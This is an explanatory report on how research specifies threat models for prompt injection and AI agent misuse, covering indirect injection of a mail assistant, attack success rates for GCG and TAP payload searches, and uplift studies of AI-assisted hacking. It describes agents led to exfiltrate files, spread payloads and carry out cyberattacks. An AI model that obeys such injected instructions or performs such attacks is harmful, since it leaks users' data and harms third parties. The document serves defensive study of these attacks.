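# Threat Models and Disclosure Norms in Research on Prompt Injection and AI Agent Misuse

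## Prompt injection, agent misuse and threat models

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model. The attacker writes text that makes the model follow their instructions instead of those of its user or its operator (the company or developer running the software). A plain chatbot usually just gives a strange answer, but an agent, which is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools such as email, a browser or a shell, can delete a file or leak a document. Agent misuse is a related problem in which the agent's own user uses it to attack someone else.

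Researchers have published many prompt injection and agent misuse attacks. A claim like "this assistant leaks your mail" holds only under certain assumptions about who the attacker is, what they know, which defences were running and how many tries the attack took. A threat model states such assumptions by specifying what needs protecting, from whom, and what that attacker knows, controls and wants.

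### What an agent does with a request

Suppose a mail assistant has tools to list and open unread messages in one person's mailbox, search old mail and send new mail. The user asks it to summarise the unread messages. One of them is from an attacker who wants the assistant to forward a contract stored elsewhere in the mailbox to an outside address.

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's work as a loop. The agent starts with its developer's system prompt and the user's request. It may fetch documents from a database and write out its reasoning. Then the model generates a tool call, a piece of text that names a tool and its parameters. Only the harness, the software around the model, runs tool calls, and it also holds permissions, approvals and filters. It adds the call's result to the context, the running text the model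 reads before producing its next output, and the loop starts again.

After a few rounds, the mail assistant's context contains the system prompt, the user's request, the agent's earlier tool calls and the full text of every unread message, including the attacker's. If the attack works, the model next issues one call to search for the contract and another to send a message with it attached. The harness runs both because the user has permission to search and send. The user still gets a summary, which may not mention the forwarding.

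### Why a parser cannot help

In September 2022 Riley Goodside posted examples in which the language model GPT-3, asked to translate a passage, followed an instruction inside the passage instead. A day later the developer Simon Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed calling this prompt injection, by analogy with an older attack, SQL injection.

SQL is a language for querying databases. If a program builds a query by inserting a visitor's input directly into a command, a visitor who types a fragment of SQL into a name field can get the database to run it. Parameterised queries prevent this: the program sends the command with a placeholder for the name, and sends the name separately. Because SQL has a grammar, the database's parser can determine the command's structure without the name, and so treats whatever the visitor typed only as a value.

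Willison hoped language models could separate instructions from data, with one slot for each. A reader pointed out that OpenAI already offered a model with both slots, and that text in the data slot could still take over the model. Four days after naming the attack, Willison (2022) wrote in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection. By April 2023, he thought the two-slot solution would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build on the architectures of the time.

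Both slots end up in a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), which the model uses to predict the next token. Developers put markers around the system prompt, the user's turn and the tool results, but those markers are more text in the sequence, and no parser enforces them.

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, turned this into something measurable. Write g(instructions, data) for the distribution of a model's outputs. Take a task s, some data d and a short probe x, which is itself a small request. The separation score is

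sep(g) = E D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) )

where D measures how far apart two distributions are and E averages over many examples. A model that simply joins its two inputs together scores zero, since moving the probe from one slot to the other changes nothing. A model that treats data purely as data should score high.

The researchers chose probes with a telltale answer. For example, the data for a sentiment-analysis task might include a question about the name for a group of crows. If the word "murder" appears in the output, the model has answered the question instead of analysing it. The researchers took the cases where the telltale word appeared when the probe was among the instructions, and measured the share of those in which it did not appear when the probe was in the data. Across 9,160 such examples, no model they tested achieved high separation. Prompt engineering and fine-tuning either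 failed to help much or made the models less useful.

Their opening example is a simulated mail client with no attacker. A colleague's friendly message asks the recipient to send back a confirmation, and the model sends one, even though its instructions were only to summarise and to ignore requests in emails.

Those models date from 2024, and later ones resist better. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) offers newer evidence on the mechanism. It used a different kind of probe to read from a model's internal state which speaker the model attributes each token to. The style of the text affected this attribution more than the tags marking who was speaking. If this holds generally, the mail assistant is exposed, because the sender of an email can write in any style without having any control over the harness's tags.

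Some security people now think comparing prompt injection to SQL injection does harm. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C warns that the comparison leads web developers to expect an equivalent fix. He prefers the older idea of a confused deputy, a privileged program that someone without those privileges tricks into acting for them. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that a language model is "inherently confusable", so they should limit what it can do once confused. OpenAI also said that month that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully "solved", as quoted in Fortune (2025).

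*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) points out that the missing boundary means no defence inside the model can come with a guarantee. This doesn't mean that every such defence always fails, though people sometimes draw that conclusion, and it leaves open what a harness can enforce from outside the model.

### Greshake and indirect injection

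In Goodside's examples, the user was the attacker. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) studied attacks in which the user is innocent and the instructions are in content that the model retrieves. They called this indirect prompt injection.

The researchers built a chat application on OpenAI's models, with mock tools for search, web pages, email, an address book and a memory. The tools returned only content the researchers had prepared, and none could affect a real system. In one test, an incoming email contained the payload (text or other content carrying the attacker's instructions), and the agent emailed it to the user's contacts, as a computer worm would. In another, the agent wrote part of the payload into its memory. After a reset, the user asked the agent to check its memory, and the attacker regained control of the agent.

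They also tested a real product, Microsoft's Bing Chat, through a browser sidebar that let the chatbot read the open page. Instructions on the page that were invisible to a human reader steered the chatbot, including kinds that Bing blocked when a user typed them into the chat. GitHub Copilot, which completes programmers' code, was harder to manipulate. The injections worked in small examples but were much less effective inside larger applications.

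These results are demonstrations, meaning they show that an attack works at least once under the stated conditions. Greshake and colleagues left measuring success rates to later work, but they reported that their payloads often worked as first written, which suggests that the attack took little effort in early 2023. It has become harder since. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), blunt commands now work much less well, and the most effective real-world attacks increasingly resemble the social engineering used on people.

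Greshake and colleagues reported their findings to OpenAI and Microsoft. Such reports follow the software-security custom of coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw tells those who can fix it before telling the public, with an agreed or announced date for publication. The delay protects users while the vendor works on a fix, and the date keeps the vendor from putting it off indefinitely. Prompt injection fits this custom awkwardly because a vendor can block one route from the inbox to the outside world, but nobody can patch the underlying weakness, so the wait for a fix may never end. Greshake and colleagues called it a grey area whether they had found a new vulnerability, since everyone knew by then that prompts steer models. They published their attack prompts, arguing that users should know the risks and that defence research was urgent. To avoid harming anyone, they tested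 Bing Chat on local files and planted nothing on public pages.

### Who attacks, and who gets hurt

People often mix up the terms for these attacks. Willison (2024) complained that he kept seeing "prompt injection" used to mean jailbreaking. Researchers can classify most cases by asking who is attacking and who suffers if the attack works.

In indirect prompt injection, a third party attacks by placing text in content the agent reads while working, and the victim is often the user. The attacker's message to the mail assistant is an example.

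In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, and the target is whatever the operator wants to protect. In September 2022, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work. Users soon got it to reveal its instructions and make threats, which embarrassed the startup.

A jailbreak is a user's attempt to make a model produce what its developer has trained it to refuse. If the output is usable, any harm tends to fall on third parties. In agent misuse, the user also targets third parties, but the agent itself carries out the harmful act, as when a user has a mail assistant send fraudulent invoices to everyone in the address book. The user may need to jailbreak the agent first, or the agent may simply comply.

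The categories overlap, since a malicious instruction in an email can use a jailbreaking technique. Definitions also differ. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, counts direct injection as prompt injection, while OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* reserves the term for attacks by a third party who is neither the user nor the AI. A product could therefore be "vulnerable to prompt injection" under NIST's definition but not under OpenAI's.

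### The parts of a threat model

Narisetty and colleagues remark that disagreements about whether a defence works are often disagreements about the threat model. Their own threat model is a useful example because they specify most of its parts.

A threat model begins with assets, the things worth protecting. For an agent, these are the integrity of its consequential actions (sends, writes, payments) and the confidentiality of the data it can reach. Trust boundaries come next. These are the points where less trusted material enters a more trusted part of the system. Narisetty and colleagues trust only the system prompt and the user's own words. They treat web pages, emails, tool results, the agent's stored memory and the output of other agents as untrusted. They admit that even the user's words can be a problem, since a user may paste in text from a stranger.

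The attacker's position is what the attacker can access or control. NIST distinguishes control over training data, the ability to query the model, control over resources the model will read, and control over the model itself. Indirect injection requires only control over those resources, which for a mail assistant means the ability to send an email.

An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box access, where the attacker has the model's weights and gradients, to black-box access, where the attacker sees only outputs. Of the 37 attack papers that Wang and colleagues collected, 28 assume black-box access. The attacker's resources are time, money, computing power and number of tries. The attacker's goal has to be specific enough for an observer to tell whether the attack succeeded. Exclusions are the attacks a study leaves out. Narisetty and colleagues, for instance, exclude attackers who control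 the model's weights or the layer that enforces the rules.

Security engineers usually assume that the attacker knows how a system's defences work. This follows Kerckhoffs's principle, set out by Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883 for military ciphers, which holds that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about the system except the key. Narisetty and colleagues likewise assume an attacker who knows the design of the system and any defence in it. Adaptive attacks, which are built against a particular defence, start from this assumption. It is realistic for commercial agents, because anyone can buy an account and experiment, and system prompts leak. NIST cites work in which a small fixed set of queries extracted more than 60% of prompts for some models and datasets. However, many agent defences have no equivalent of a cipher's secret key, so an attacker who knows the design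 may know everything about the defence.

### The mail assistant's threat model

In the base case, the harness does not filter injected text and sends mail without the user's approval, so the model's training is the only defence.

| Part | Mail assistant |
|---|---|
| Assets | Confidentiality of the contract and the rest of the mailbox; integrity of mail sent in the user's name |
| Trust boundaries | The system prompt and the user's request are trusted; subject lines, message bodies and attachments are not. A second boundary lies at the send tool, where data leaves the mailbox |
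| Attacker's position | A stranger who can email the user, with no login and no view of the mailbox or the agent's output |
| Knowledge | The product, its tools and its defences, and the fact that the contract exists; black-box access to the model. The attacker does not know the user's exact request or the other unread messages |
| Resources | An email account, a subscription to the same assistant for rehearsal, and one message to the target |
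| Goal | A copy of the contract reaches an address the attacker controls; an unsent draft counts as failure |
| Exclusions | A dishonest user, stolen passwords, a breach at the mail provider, tampering with the model or its training data, and tricks aimed at the human reader |

The UT Austin course slides *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta* cite EchoLeak, a flaw through which a single email made Microsoft's Copilot send out files. The trifecta, Willison's term, is the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. Removing any one of them keeps the data from getting out, but the mail assistant has all three.

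Small changes to the table can change the outcome. One example is a change in the user's request, which the attacker has to guess. OpenAI describes an email attack on ChatGPT, which outside researchers reported in 2025, that aimed to extract an employee's details and submit them to an outside address. In testing, it worked 50% of the time when the user asked for deep research on the day's emails and told the agent to check every source that might bear on a new employee process. That request comes close to telling the agent to go where the attacker's message directs it. OpenAI doesn't report the number of trials or a success rate for a narrower request, but it advises users against broad instructions, such as telling an agent to review their email and take whatever action is needed.

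David C relays the rule that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. A stranger has no right to send mail from the user's account, so an assistant that has just read a stranger's message should lose access to the send tool. That would prevent the theft of the contract, but it would also stop the assistant from answering the stranger on its own, and replying to people is a large part of why anyone wants a mail assistant.

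## How studies specify an outside attacker

An outside attacker is neither the agent's user nor its operator, like the stranger who emails the mail assistant. Every outside attacker needs a way to put text where the agent will read it. Beyond that, researchers decide how much of the agent's input the attacker controls, whether the attacker can query the model or inspect its weights, what the attacker knows about the user's task, whether the attacker sees the agent's responses, and what the attacker wants. These choices can change a result a lot, and papers often leave some of them out.

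### Which channel, and how much of it

In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) give the attacker control of content that an outsider could plausibly write, such as an email body, a document or a web page. They test attacks in AgentDojo, a simulated environment with four task suites covering office work (including email), banking, travel and Slack messaging. AgentDojo puts the payload in a slot inside otherwise ordinary content, so the attacker may control only part of what a tool returns.

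*IterInject* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who can replace the entire content of one source. This is realistic for an email, since the sender writes the whole message. It would overstate most outsiders' control over a shop's product page, where they can only add a review, which the agent reads alongside text they don't control. On AgentDojo, however, Chen and colleagues use the benchmark's own injection slots, so the experiment sometimes gives the attacker less control than the threat model does.

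He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, assume a stronger attacker, who can put arbitrary text into the results of tool calls, at any step and at several steps in one task. In the mail assistant example, this attacker could write the results of the search for the contract as well as the stranger's email, which would probably require having already broken into a system.

In *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (a different paper from the *Landscape* survey), Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) train agents to resist injections. They object that some earlier work, such as a 2025 paper by Liu and colleagues on detecting injections, lets the attacker modify the external environment at will. They accept that this assumption helps to validate defences, but say it overstates what attackers can do and so can't accurately show how a defence would perform in the real world. Their own attacker has "access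 only to realistic attack surfaces".

The objection is a good one for estimates of how much danger users are in. It is weaker for tests of whether a defence works, because a defence that holds against someone who writes every tool result should also hold against someone who writes one email. But if a defence fails against the stronger attacker, readers can infer little about whether it would fail against the weaker one.

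Wang and colleagues' replacement is also vague. They mention web pages and inbox messages but don't specify how much of a page or how many messages. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) are more exact in *Agent Hacks Agents*, which tests the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. For each indirect attack, the test scenario specifies one surface, such as a file, a web page or a tool response. The attacker edits only that surface, and the user's task stays the same.

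### Model access and knowledge of the task

A white-box attacker can use the model's gradients to see how small changes to the input would change the output. A black-box attacker can't, but some services offer an intermediate level of access by returning the probabilities the model assigned to its tokens along with the text. These can show an attacker who is still failing that a change made the desired reply slightly more likely, even when the text looks like the same refusal. Chen and colleagues explicitly exclude this access, so their attacker sees no logits, the raw scores from which a model calculates probabilities. The term "grey-box" doesn't always mean that an attacker can see probabilities. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, uses it for an attacker who knows the architecture but not the weights.

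Knowledge of the task is a separate question. Hofer and colleagues distinguish a single-task attacker, who knows the user's exact request and the contents of the environment, down to file names and addresses, from a task-universal attacker, who knows only the sort of thing users ask. Write x for the payload, c for everything else the model reads, and y for the reply the attacker wants. The single-task attacker looks for the x that maximises

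P( y | c, x )

while the task-universal attacker has k sample tasks and looks for one x that maximises the sum

P( y₁ | c₁, x ) + … + P( yₖ | cₖ, x )

in the hope that it will also work on tasks outside the sample. Both attackers know the agent's design, including its prompt templates and the format of its tool calls.

To compare these attackers, the researchers took five user tasks and four attacker goals from each AgentDojo suite and combined them into 80 pairs in total. They attacked two small open-weights models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, and OpenAI's GPT-5. AgentDojo's code measured success by checking the environment afterwards, for example whether the agent had sent the email.

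The white-box method, GCG, surrounds the attacker's request with short strings of tokens and uses gradients to find replacement tokens that make the model more likely to comply, which leaves text that is mostly gibberish. The black-box method, TAP, uses one language model to write payloads and another to score the agent's responses, then builds on the most promising attempts. Its payloads read like normal text. The researchers ran each search four times and tried each resulting payload six times, which gives 80 × 4 × 6 = 1,920 runs for each method on each model. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of those runs in which the attacker's action took place.

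| Attack | Target | ASR, one known task | ASR, across tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG (white-box) | Qwen3-4B | 23.0% | 24.1% |
| TAP (black-box), GPT-5 writes the payloads | Qwen3-4B | 44.6% | 45.2% |
| TAP, GPT-5-mini writes the payloads | Qwen3-4B | 36.6% | 10.7% |
| TAP, GPT-5 writes the payloads | GPT-5 | 4.5% | 4.7% |
| TAP, GPT-5-mini writes the payloads | GPT-5 | 2.8% | 0.4% |

On Qwen3-4B, the attacker with less access did almost twice as well as the attacker with the model's weights. The first used TAP, with GPT-5 writing the payloads, and the second used a gradient-based search. Because anyone with the weights can also run TAP, the experiment compared two search methods rather than the value of access.

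A further test suggests that gradients contributed little to GCG's success. When Hofer and colleagues replaced its gradient-guided choice of tokens with random proposals on two of the four suites, ASR was about 33%, compared with 25% for ordinary GCG. The random version still needs the probability of the desired reply to choose the best proposal. For this kind of attack, seeing probabilities may therefore be about as useful as having the weights, although the researchers did not test this through a commercial service.

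Being able to query the target itself seems to matter more. GCG payloads built on the open models succeeded less than 1% of the time on GPT-5. In a separate test on 20 task pairs, the researchers took payloads that had worked on Qwen3-4B and tried them on seven other models. The payloads succeeded in 22% to 36% of runs on larger Qwen models, but in less than 2% on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the success rate reached 7.7% with the task-universal payloads. The same pattern appeared in a large public red-teaming competition, where 95 attacks that worked on Qwen failed on every closed model. However, the transfer test used only GCG's gibberish payloads, and plain-language ones may transfer better.

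The task-universal results suggest that defenders cannot rely on attackers guessing the user's request wrongly. The researchers optimised these payloads on 18 task pairs from three suites and left out travel, yet average ASR matched that of payloads tailored to each task. On GPT-5, the task-universal payloads succeeded at least once on 30% of the pairs, about twice the share for the tailored ones.

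But this depends on which model writes the payloads. When GPT-5-mini wrote them, the attack success rate on Qwen3-4B fell from 36.6% for a known task to 10.7% across tasks. GPT-5, as the target, also resisted every task-universal attack in the travel suite, so an attacker who didn't know the user's exact task still benefited from knowing the general field.

### Whether the attacker sees the agent's responses

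TAP needs feedback, so after each attempt the model writing the payloads receives the agent's full reply and any tool calls the agent made. This search runs inside the victim's simulated environment. The threat model in Hofer and colleagues, however, gives a black-box attacker text outputs in response to queries, which sounds like the access provided by an ordinary account with a model provider.

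*IterInject* has a similar gap. Chen and colleagues say their attacker doesn't know the user's instruction but may watch the agent's visible tool calls and their results. After each attempt, a program labels the outcome as success, partial success, detected or ignored, and adds an explanation. A language model uses the label and explanation to rewrite the payload, and then the agent does the user's task again. A real user wouldn't repeat a request each time the attacker revised the payload. The attacker could test payloads on their own copy of the agent, but would then have to guess the user's instruction, which they don't know under the threat model.

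Refining the attacks with this feedback made them succeed much more often. Chen and colleagues tested parts of their method on the model Qwen3.5-27B with InjecAgent, a benchmark that mostly tests whether an agent follows an injected instruction in a single step. Their starting templates alone caused a harmful action in 24.2% of 120 cases and completed a data theft in 18.8% of 128. Refinement raised those figures to 66.7% and 34.4%. Some of the gain must come from having more tries, since the refined attacks took 2.45 rounds on average instead of one.

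Mao and colleagues separate practice from attack more cleanly. Their system observes how an agent responds on one set of tasks and records explanations of why attacks succeed. It then gets one attempt at each task in a different set, with no feedback. AgentDyn is the only one of their three scenarios that consists entirely of indirect injection. There, the attack succeeded on an average of 25.0% of 56 tasks in Claude Code and 20.2% in Codex, across three underlying models. This setup is much closer to a stranger who practises at home and then sends one email, though the attacker still knows the context of the task.

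He et al. describe two attackers. The "realistic" attacker knows nothing about the agent's architecture, its defences or the user's task, and sees no inputs or outputs, while the "adaptive" attacker knows and sees all of these. Their defence stopped every attack from fixed sets and let through 6.6% of optimised attacks on Gemini 2.5. Several assumptions changed at once, so these two results don't show how much the attacker gained from knowing the task and how much from watching the responses.

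### What the attacker wants

A specific action, such as a payment, is the easiest goal to check because the agent either sent the money or didn't. He and colleagues divide such goals by whether the attacker needs a tool that the user's task doesn't. If the user wants a summary and the attacker wants a payment, the harness can withhold the payment tool. If the user wants the summary published and the attacker only wants to change its text, withholding tools won't help. They exclude goals that involve no tool, such as getting a model to write a biased paper review. They also exclude cases where the user hands the decision to untrusted content, for example by asking the agent to complete a to-do list that an attacker can edit.

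Data theft is a harder goal to define because it has two stages, retrieving the data and then sending it to the attacker. In Chen and colleagues' InjecAgent tests, the model MiniMax-M2.7 retrieved the data the attacker wanted in 75.0% of cases but sent it in only 44.5%. A study could report either number as the rate at which the agent "leaks" data.

None of these five teams makes disruption the attacker's main goal, and Chu calls attacks on availability rare for agents. But several of the papers measure how often the agent completes the user's task during an attack, and each failure would be a success for an attacker who only wanted to make the agent useless. The measurement also matters to an attacker who wants to go unnoticed. In Chen and colleagues' AgentDojo tests, the DeepSeek model carried out the attacker's goal in 47.8% of 510 cases, but it completed both that goal and the user's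 task in only 28.8%.

### Five threat models side by side

The table follows each paper's threat-model section. Notes in the cells identify where an experiment fills a gap in that section or goes beyond it.

| Study | Channel | Model access | User's task and tools | Agent's responses | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hofer and colleagues | Content the attacker can write to; a slot in the tests | White-box or black-box | Knows the tools and prompt templates; knows either the exact task or only typical ones | Text outputs; the TAP search also reads tool calls | Specific unauthorised tool calls |
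| He and colleagues | Any tool result, at any step | "Realistic": no knowledge of the agent. "Adaptive": complete knowledge, though access to weights is unclear | Unknown or fully known | None or all | A malicious task that needs tools |
| Chen and colleagues | Whole content of one source | Black-box, without logits | No access to the user's instruction or the system prompt; knowledge of tools not stated | Visible tool calls and results | One target action |
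| Mao and colleagues (indirect attacks) | One surface that the scenario names | Internals hidden; knows which agent and model it faces | Knows the task context and public tool interface | Yes in rehearsal, no in the final test | An action the scenario's judge counts as harmful |
| Wang and colleagues (*Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning*) | "Realistic" surfaces, such as web pages and inbox messages | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated; one experiment trains the attacker on the target's responses | Making the agent follow the attacker's commands |

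Wang and colleagues leave the most for the reader to infer about their attacker, which is awkward because they criticise other papers' attackers as unrealistic. In their hardest test, a separate attacker model trains against each target for 20 rounds, with rewards that depend on the target's responses. The benchmark combines 17 user tasks with 30 attacker instructions, and the researchers split the 510 combinations at random into 310 for training, 100 for validation and 100 for testing. The attacker has therefore almost certainly trained on every user task in the test, paired with other instructions. This is a sensible way to test a defence, and the attacker's channel is realistic, but its opportunities to practise are quite unrealistic.

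The other papers leave smaller gaps. Mao and colleagues don't explain how an outsider learns the task context. None of the five threat models specifies whether a payload may survive into a later session. Chu calls this persistence and treats it as a basic property of an attacker.

### What practitioners said in 2023

Criticism that studies assume overly capable attackers predates most AI agents. Between April and July 2023, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who worked with AI in industry and compared their answers with the assumptions in academic attacks. Much of that academic literature concerned classifiers. The attack in it most similar to prompt injection is evasion, in which an attacker alters an input so that a trained model gets it wrong.

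White-box evasion requires access to the model and a way to submit inputs. Only 4.1% of respondents said outsiders had both. For black-box evasion, which doesn't require the model itself, the figure was 34.6%. A quarter (25.1%) gave outsiders no access to anything. Another 7.4% let outsiders submit inputs without seeing the outputs, which is roughly the position of a stranger emailing the mail assistant.

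The number of queries in the papers didn't match respondents' limits either. Of 11 black-box evasion papers, eight needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but only 4.8% of respondents reported a limit in that range. Most allowed no queries (36.5%), fewer than 100 (15.5%) or an unlimited number (15.6%). The mismatch is smaller than the 4.8% suggests, because an attack that needs 500 queries also works where there is no limit, and about 29% of respondents allowed at least 100. For attacks that tamper with training data, 13 of 16 papers assumed the attacker could alter 10% to 30% of it. Fewer than 10.7% of respondents took a share of that size from public sources.

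Grosse and colleagues concluded that research was often too generous to the attacker, though every type of attack they examined was possible somewhere. Their figures are self-reported and don't apply to agents. They did not send the questionnaire to people who said they worked only with tools like ChatGPT. If anyone can subscribe to a commercial agent, 34.6% would be a poor estimate of how often outsiders can query its model.

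### The case for a generous attacker

Mao and colleagues assume an attacker who can find out which agent and model they face and inspect the public tool interface, but cannot see the model's internals, private instructions or safety logic. This is a modest assumption for Claude Code and Codex, which people can install and study. Knowledge of the task context is a stronger assumption. An outsider might guess what a programmer will ask a coding agent to do by reading a project's public list of bugs, but would have no such list for a private mailbox.

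Hofer and colleagues' results suggest that users may not be much safer when an attacker doesn't know their exact task. When GPT-5 wrote the payloads, making them work across tasks did not reduce their effectiveness on average. Results with GPT-5-mini were much weaker, so this finding should be treated with caution, but the GPT-5 figures are probably the better guide because attackers will have better models over time.

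He et al. call their all-knowing attacker unlikely in the real world and include it as a stress test, which seems the right use for it. For estimating danger to users, a reasonable compromise is to assume the attacker has whatever time and money can buy, such as an account, a list of tools and plenty of rehearsal, but normally can't see the user's request, the rest of their mail or the agent's output.

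### Changing the mail assistant's attacker

The mail assistant's threat model already draws the line about there. A successful attack under this model supports the claim that a stranger who has practised on their own account can obtain the contract with one email, without knowing exactly what the user will ask.

If the attacker could write every message in the mailbox and every search result, the attack would probably succeed more often, but the claim would then be about someone who controls the mailbox and could probably just open the contract. A weaker attacker might only be able to add a comment to a document that a colleague then sends to the user. The original result wouldn't show that this works, because the agent would read the comment inside a document from someone else.

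If the attacker had no subscription, they would have to build the payload on a different model. A success would then be more worrying, because it would show that the attacker doesn't need access to the product, but it would also be less likely if the low transfer rates between model families apply. If the attacker had the model's weights, the claim would apply only to assistants built on open-weights models, or to attackers who had stolen the weights.

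If the attacker knows the user's exact request, the claim covers only users who make that request. In OpenAI's example, an attack worked half the time when the user gave one very broad instruction, so the result supports this narrower kind of claim. An attacker who doesn't know that the contract exists can't name it and would have to ask for anything valuable. The researchers would then have to define success differently, for example as the attacker receiving any confidential attachment. A test that planted one obvious contract in an otherwise dull mailbox would make this attack look easier than it is.

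An attacker who could watch the assistant's tool calls in the user's account and send a better email after each failure should succeed considerably more often. But that attacker would have to be someone who can read the assistant's logs, perhaps an employee of the company that runs the assistant, rather than a stranger.

The attacker's goal also affects how hard the attack is, even when the attacker is still a stranger sending a single email. Getting the assistant to send a short message to an outside address takes one tool call, while stealing the contract takes a search and then an email with the right attachment. In Chen and colleagues' tests on the model GLM-5.1, harmful actions succeeded in 44.2% of cases and complete data thefts in 22.7%. If the attacker only wants to spoil the user's summary, an email that confuses the assistant would be enough, and the test would show only that a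 stranger can disrupt the assistant's work.

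## How studies specify a malicious user

The mail assistant's threat model excludes dishonest users, such as a fraudster who wants the assistant to send fake invoices to everyone in the address book. Most of the questions about an outside attacker are easy to answer for the fraudster, who writes the request, watches the tool calls and can try again after a failure. In this case, the assets at risk belong to the recipients, who may not know that the assistant exists.

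To specify a malicious user, researchers have to state the user's skill and budget, the type of access to the model, which safeguards are off, how much a person helps the agent, and how well the target defends itself. Work on these questions has developed largely separately from work on prompt injection. For example, Chu excludes malware writing, automated phishing and other misuse by people from his survey of agent security.

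### Access, safeguards and money

Someone with a consumer account normally uses the developer's own harness, and the developer can refuse requests, watch for abuse and close the account. Someone with API access, which lets a program call the model directly, can supply their own harness with any permissions they choose, but the developer can still refuse requests and monitor use. A model's refusals may also depend on the account. OpenAI has GPT-6 Astra refuse a broader range of hacking help on accounts it considers higher risk, so a test from a trusted account may overstate how much help a higher-risk user would get.

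With open weights, the developer has no such control. In 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute compared open and closed models on hacking tasks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The paper explains that people with the weights can often easily undo a model's refusal training, and can run copies that nobody monitors. The testers met little resistance even without undoing that training. One open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past this by trying again a few times.

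Computing costs rule out few attackers. At list prices, a long attempt to attack a simulated company network (100 million tokens) cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the cheapest model also made less progress. A user can also get some of the skill they need from published research on hacking agents, since few papers report safeguards. Happe and Cito (2026) audited 54 such papers in *Recognition Without Mitigation* and found that only 15% reported a concrete measure against misuse.

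Many capability tests run with the developer's safeguards disabled. These conditions are closer to those of someone who has found a reliable jailbreak, or who will later have an equally capable open model, than to those of an ordinary customer. AISI put the wait for an equally capable open model at four to seven months for the open models it tested.

### Success with the agent and without it

A malicious user might have succeeded anyway. Uplift is the difference the agent makes for a given user and target:

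uplift = P( success with the agent ) − P( success without it )

"Without it" means whatever the user would otherwise do, which may include using a search engine, ready-made hacking tools or another model.

In one hypothetical case, a fraudster's AI assistant sends fake invoices correctly in 95 of 100 trials, but an ordinary mail-merge program would have done so in 94. In another, a novice who asks a coding agent to break into a company's network succeeds in 8 of 100 trials and would never have succeeded alone.

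| Hypothetical user | With the agent | Without it | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudster sending invoices | 95% | 94% | 1 percentage point |
| Novice breaking into a network | 8% | 0% | 8 percentage points |

The novice's attempts usually fail even with the agent's help, but the agent adds far more danger in the novice's case. If the novice tried to break into 500 similar companies, the agent would raise the expected number of break-ins from zero to 40.

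This subtraction of success rates leaves out the time a fraudster saves if setting up the mail merge takes an afternoon and asking the assistant takes a minute. The result also depends on the baseline. Once a comparable open model is available, the uplift from any one closed model shrinks because the user could have switched to the open one, even though the victims are no safer.

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) describes a randomised trial of uplift that AISI commissioned from the research institute RAND. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants worked through three chains of hacking challenges, half of them with access to AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. On the easiest chain, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among people with technical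 backgrounds. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains with or without AI, and the uplift estimates for completing a whole chain were generally not statistically significant.

Novices gained most from AI on the first questions in a chain. Aguirre and colleagues think AI gave them some basic skills, or the motivation to carry on, rather than making them better at every step. The safeguards were on, and half of the participants with AI met refusals; 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore tested lower-skilled people using 2025 chatbots with working safeguards, and it found that they gained little from AI.

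That finding was soon out of date. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a publicly available coding agent, running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in under an hour, whereas participants in the trial had had eight hours, and the total cost was less than $20. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person stepped in only to deal with processes that had hung.

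The follow-up had no new group of novices, so it isn't a second uplift trial. Still, people had almost never completed the harder chains, so the uplift on those challenges for a novice who can install Claude Code is probably close to 100 percentage points. Some of the change must come from better models and some from letting the model run the attack itself instead of advising a person, but the two studies don't show how much each contributed.

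The challenges were also passive, vulnerable systems. Sperisen and colleagues call for tests with active defenders, who may also get uplift from AI. They also saw one model save time and money by building on another model's earlier progress against the same target. Researchers who don't reset the target between runs could therefore overestimate the later model's skill.

### AISI's simulated networks

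AISI tests whole attacks on simulated networks it calls cyber ranges. In one range, The Last Ones, the agent has to complete 32 steps across about 20 machines to steal data from a protected database, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the original set-up as a simple agent with standard attack tools.

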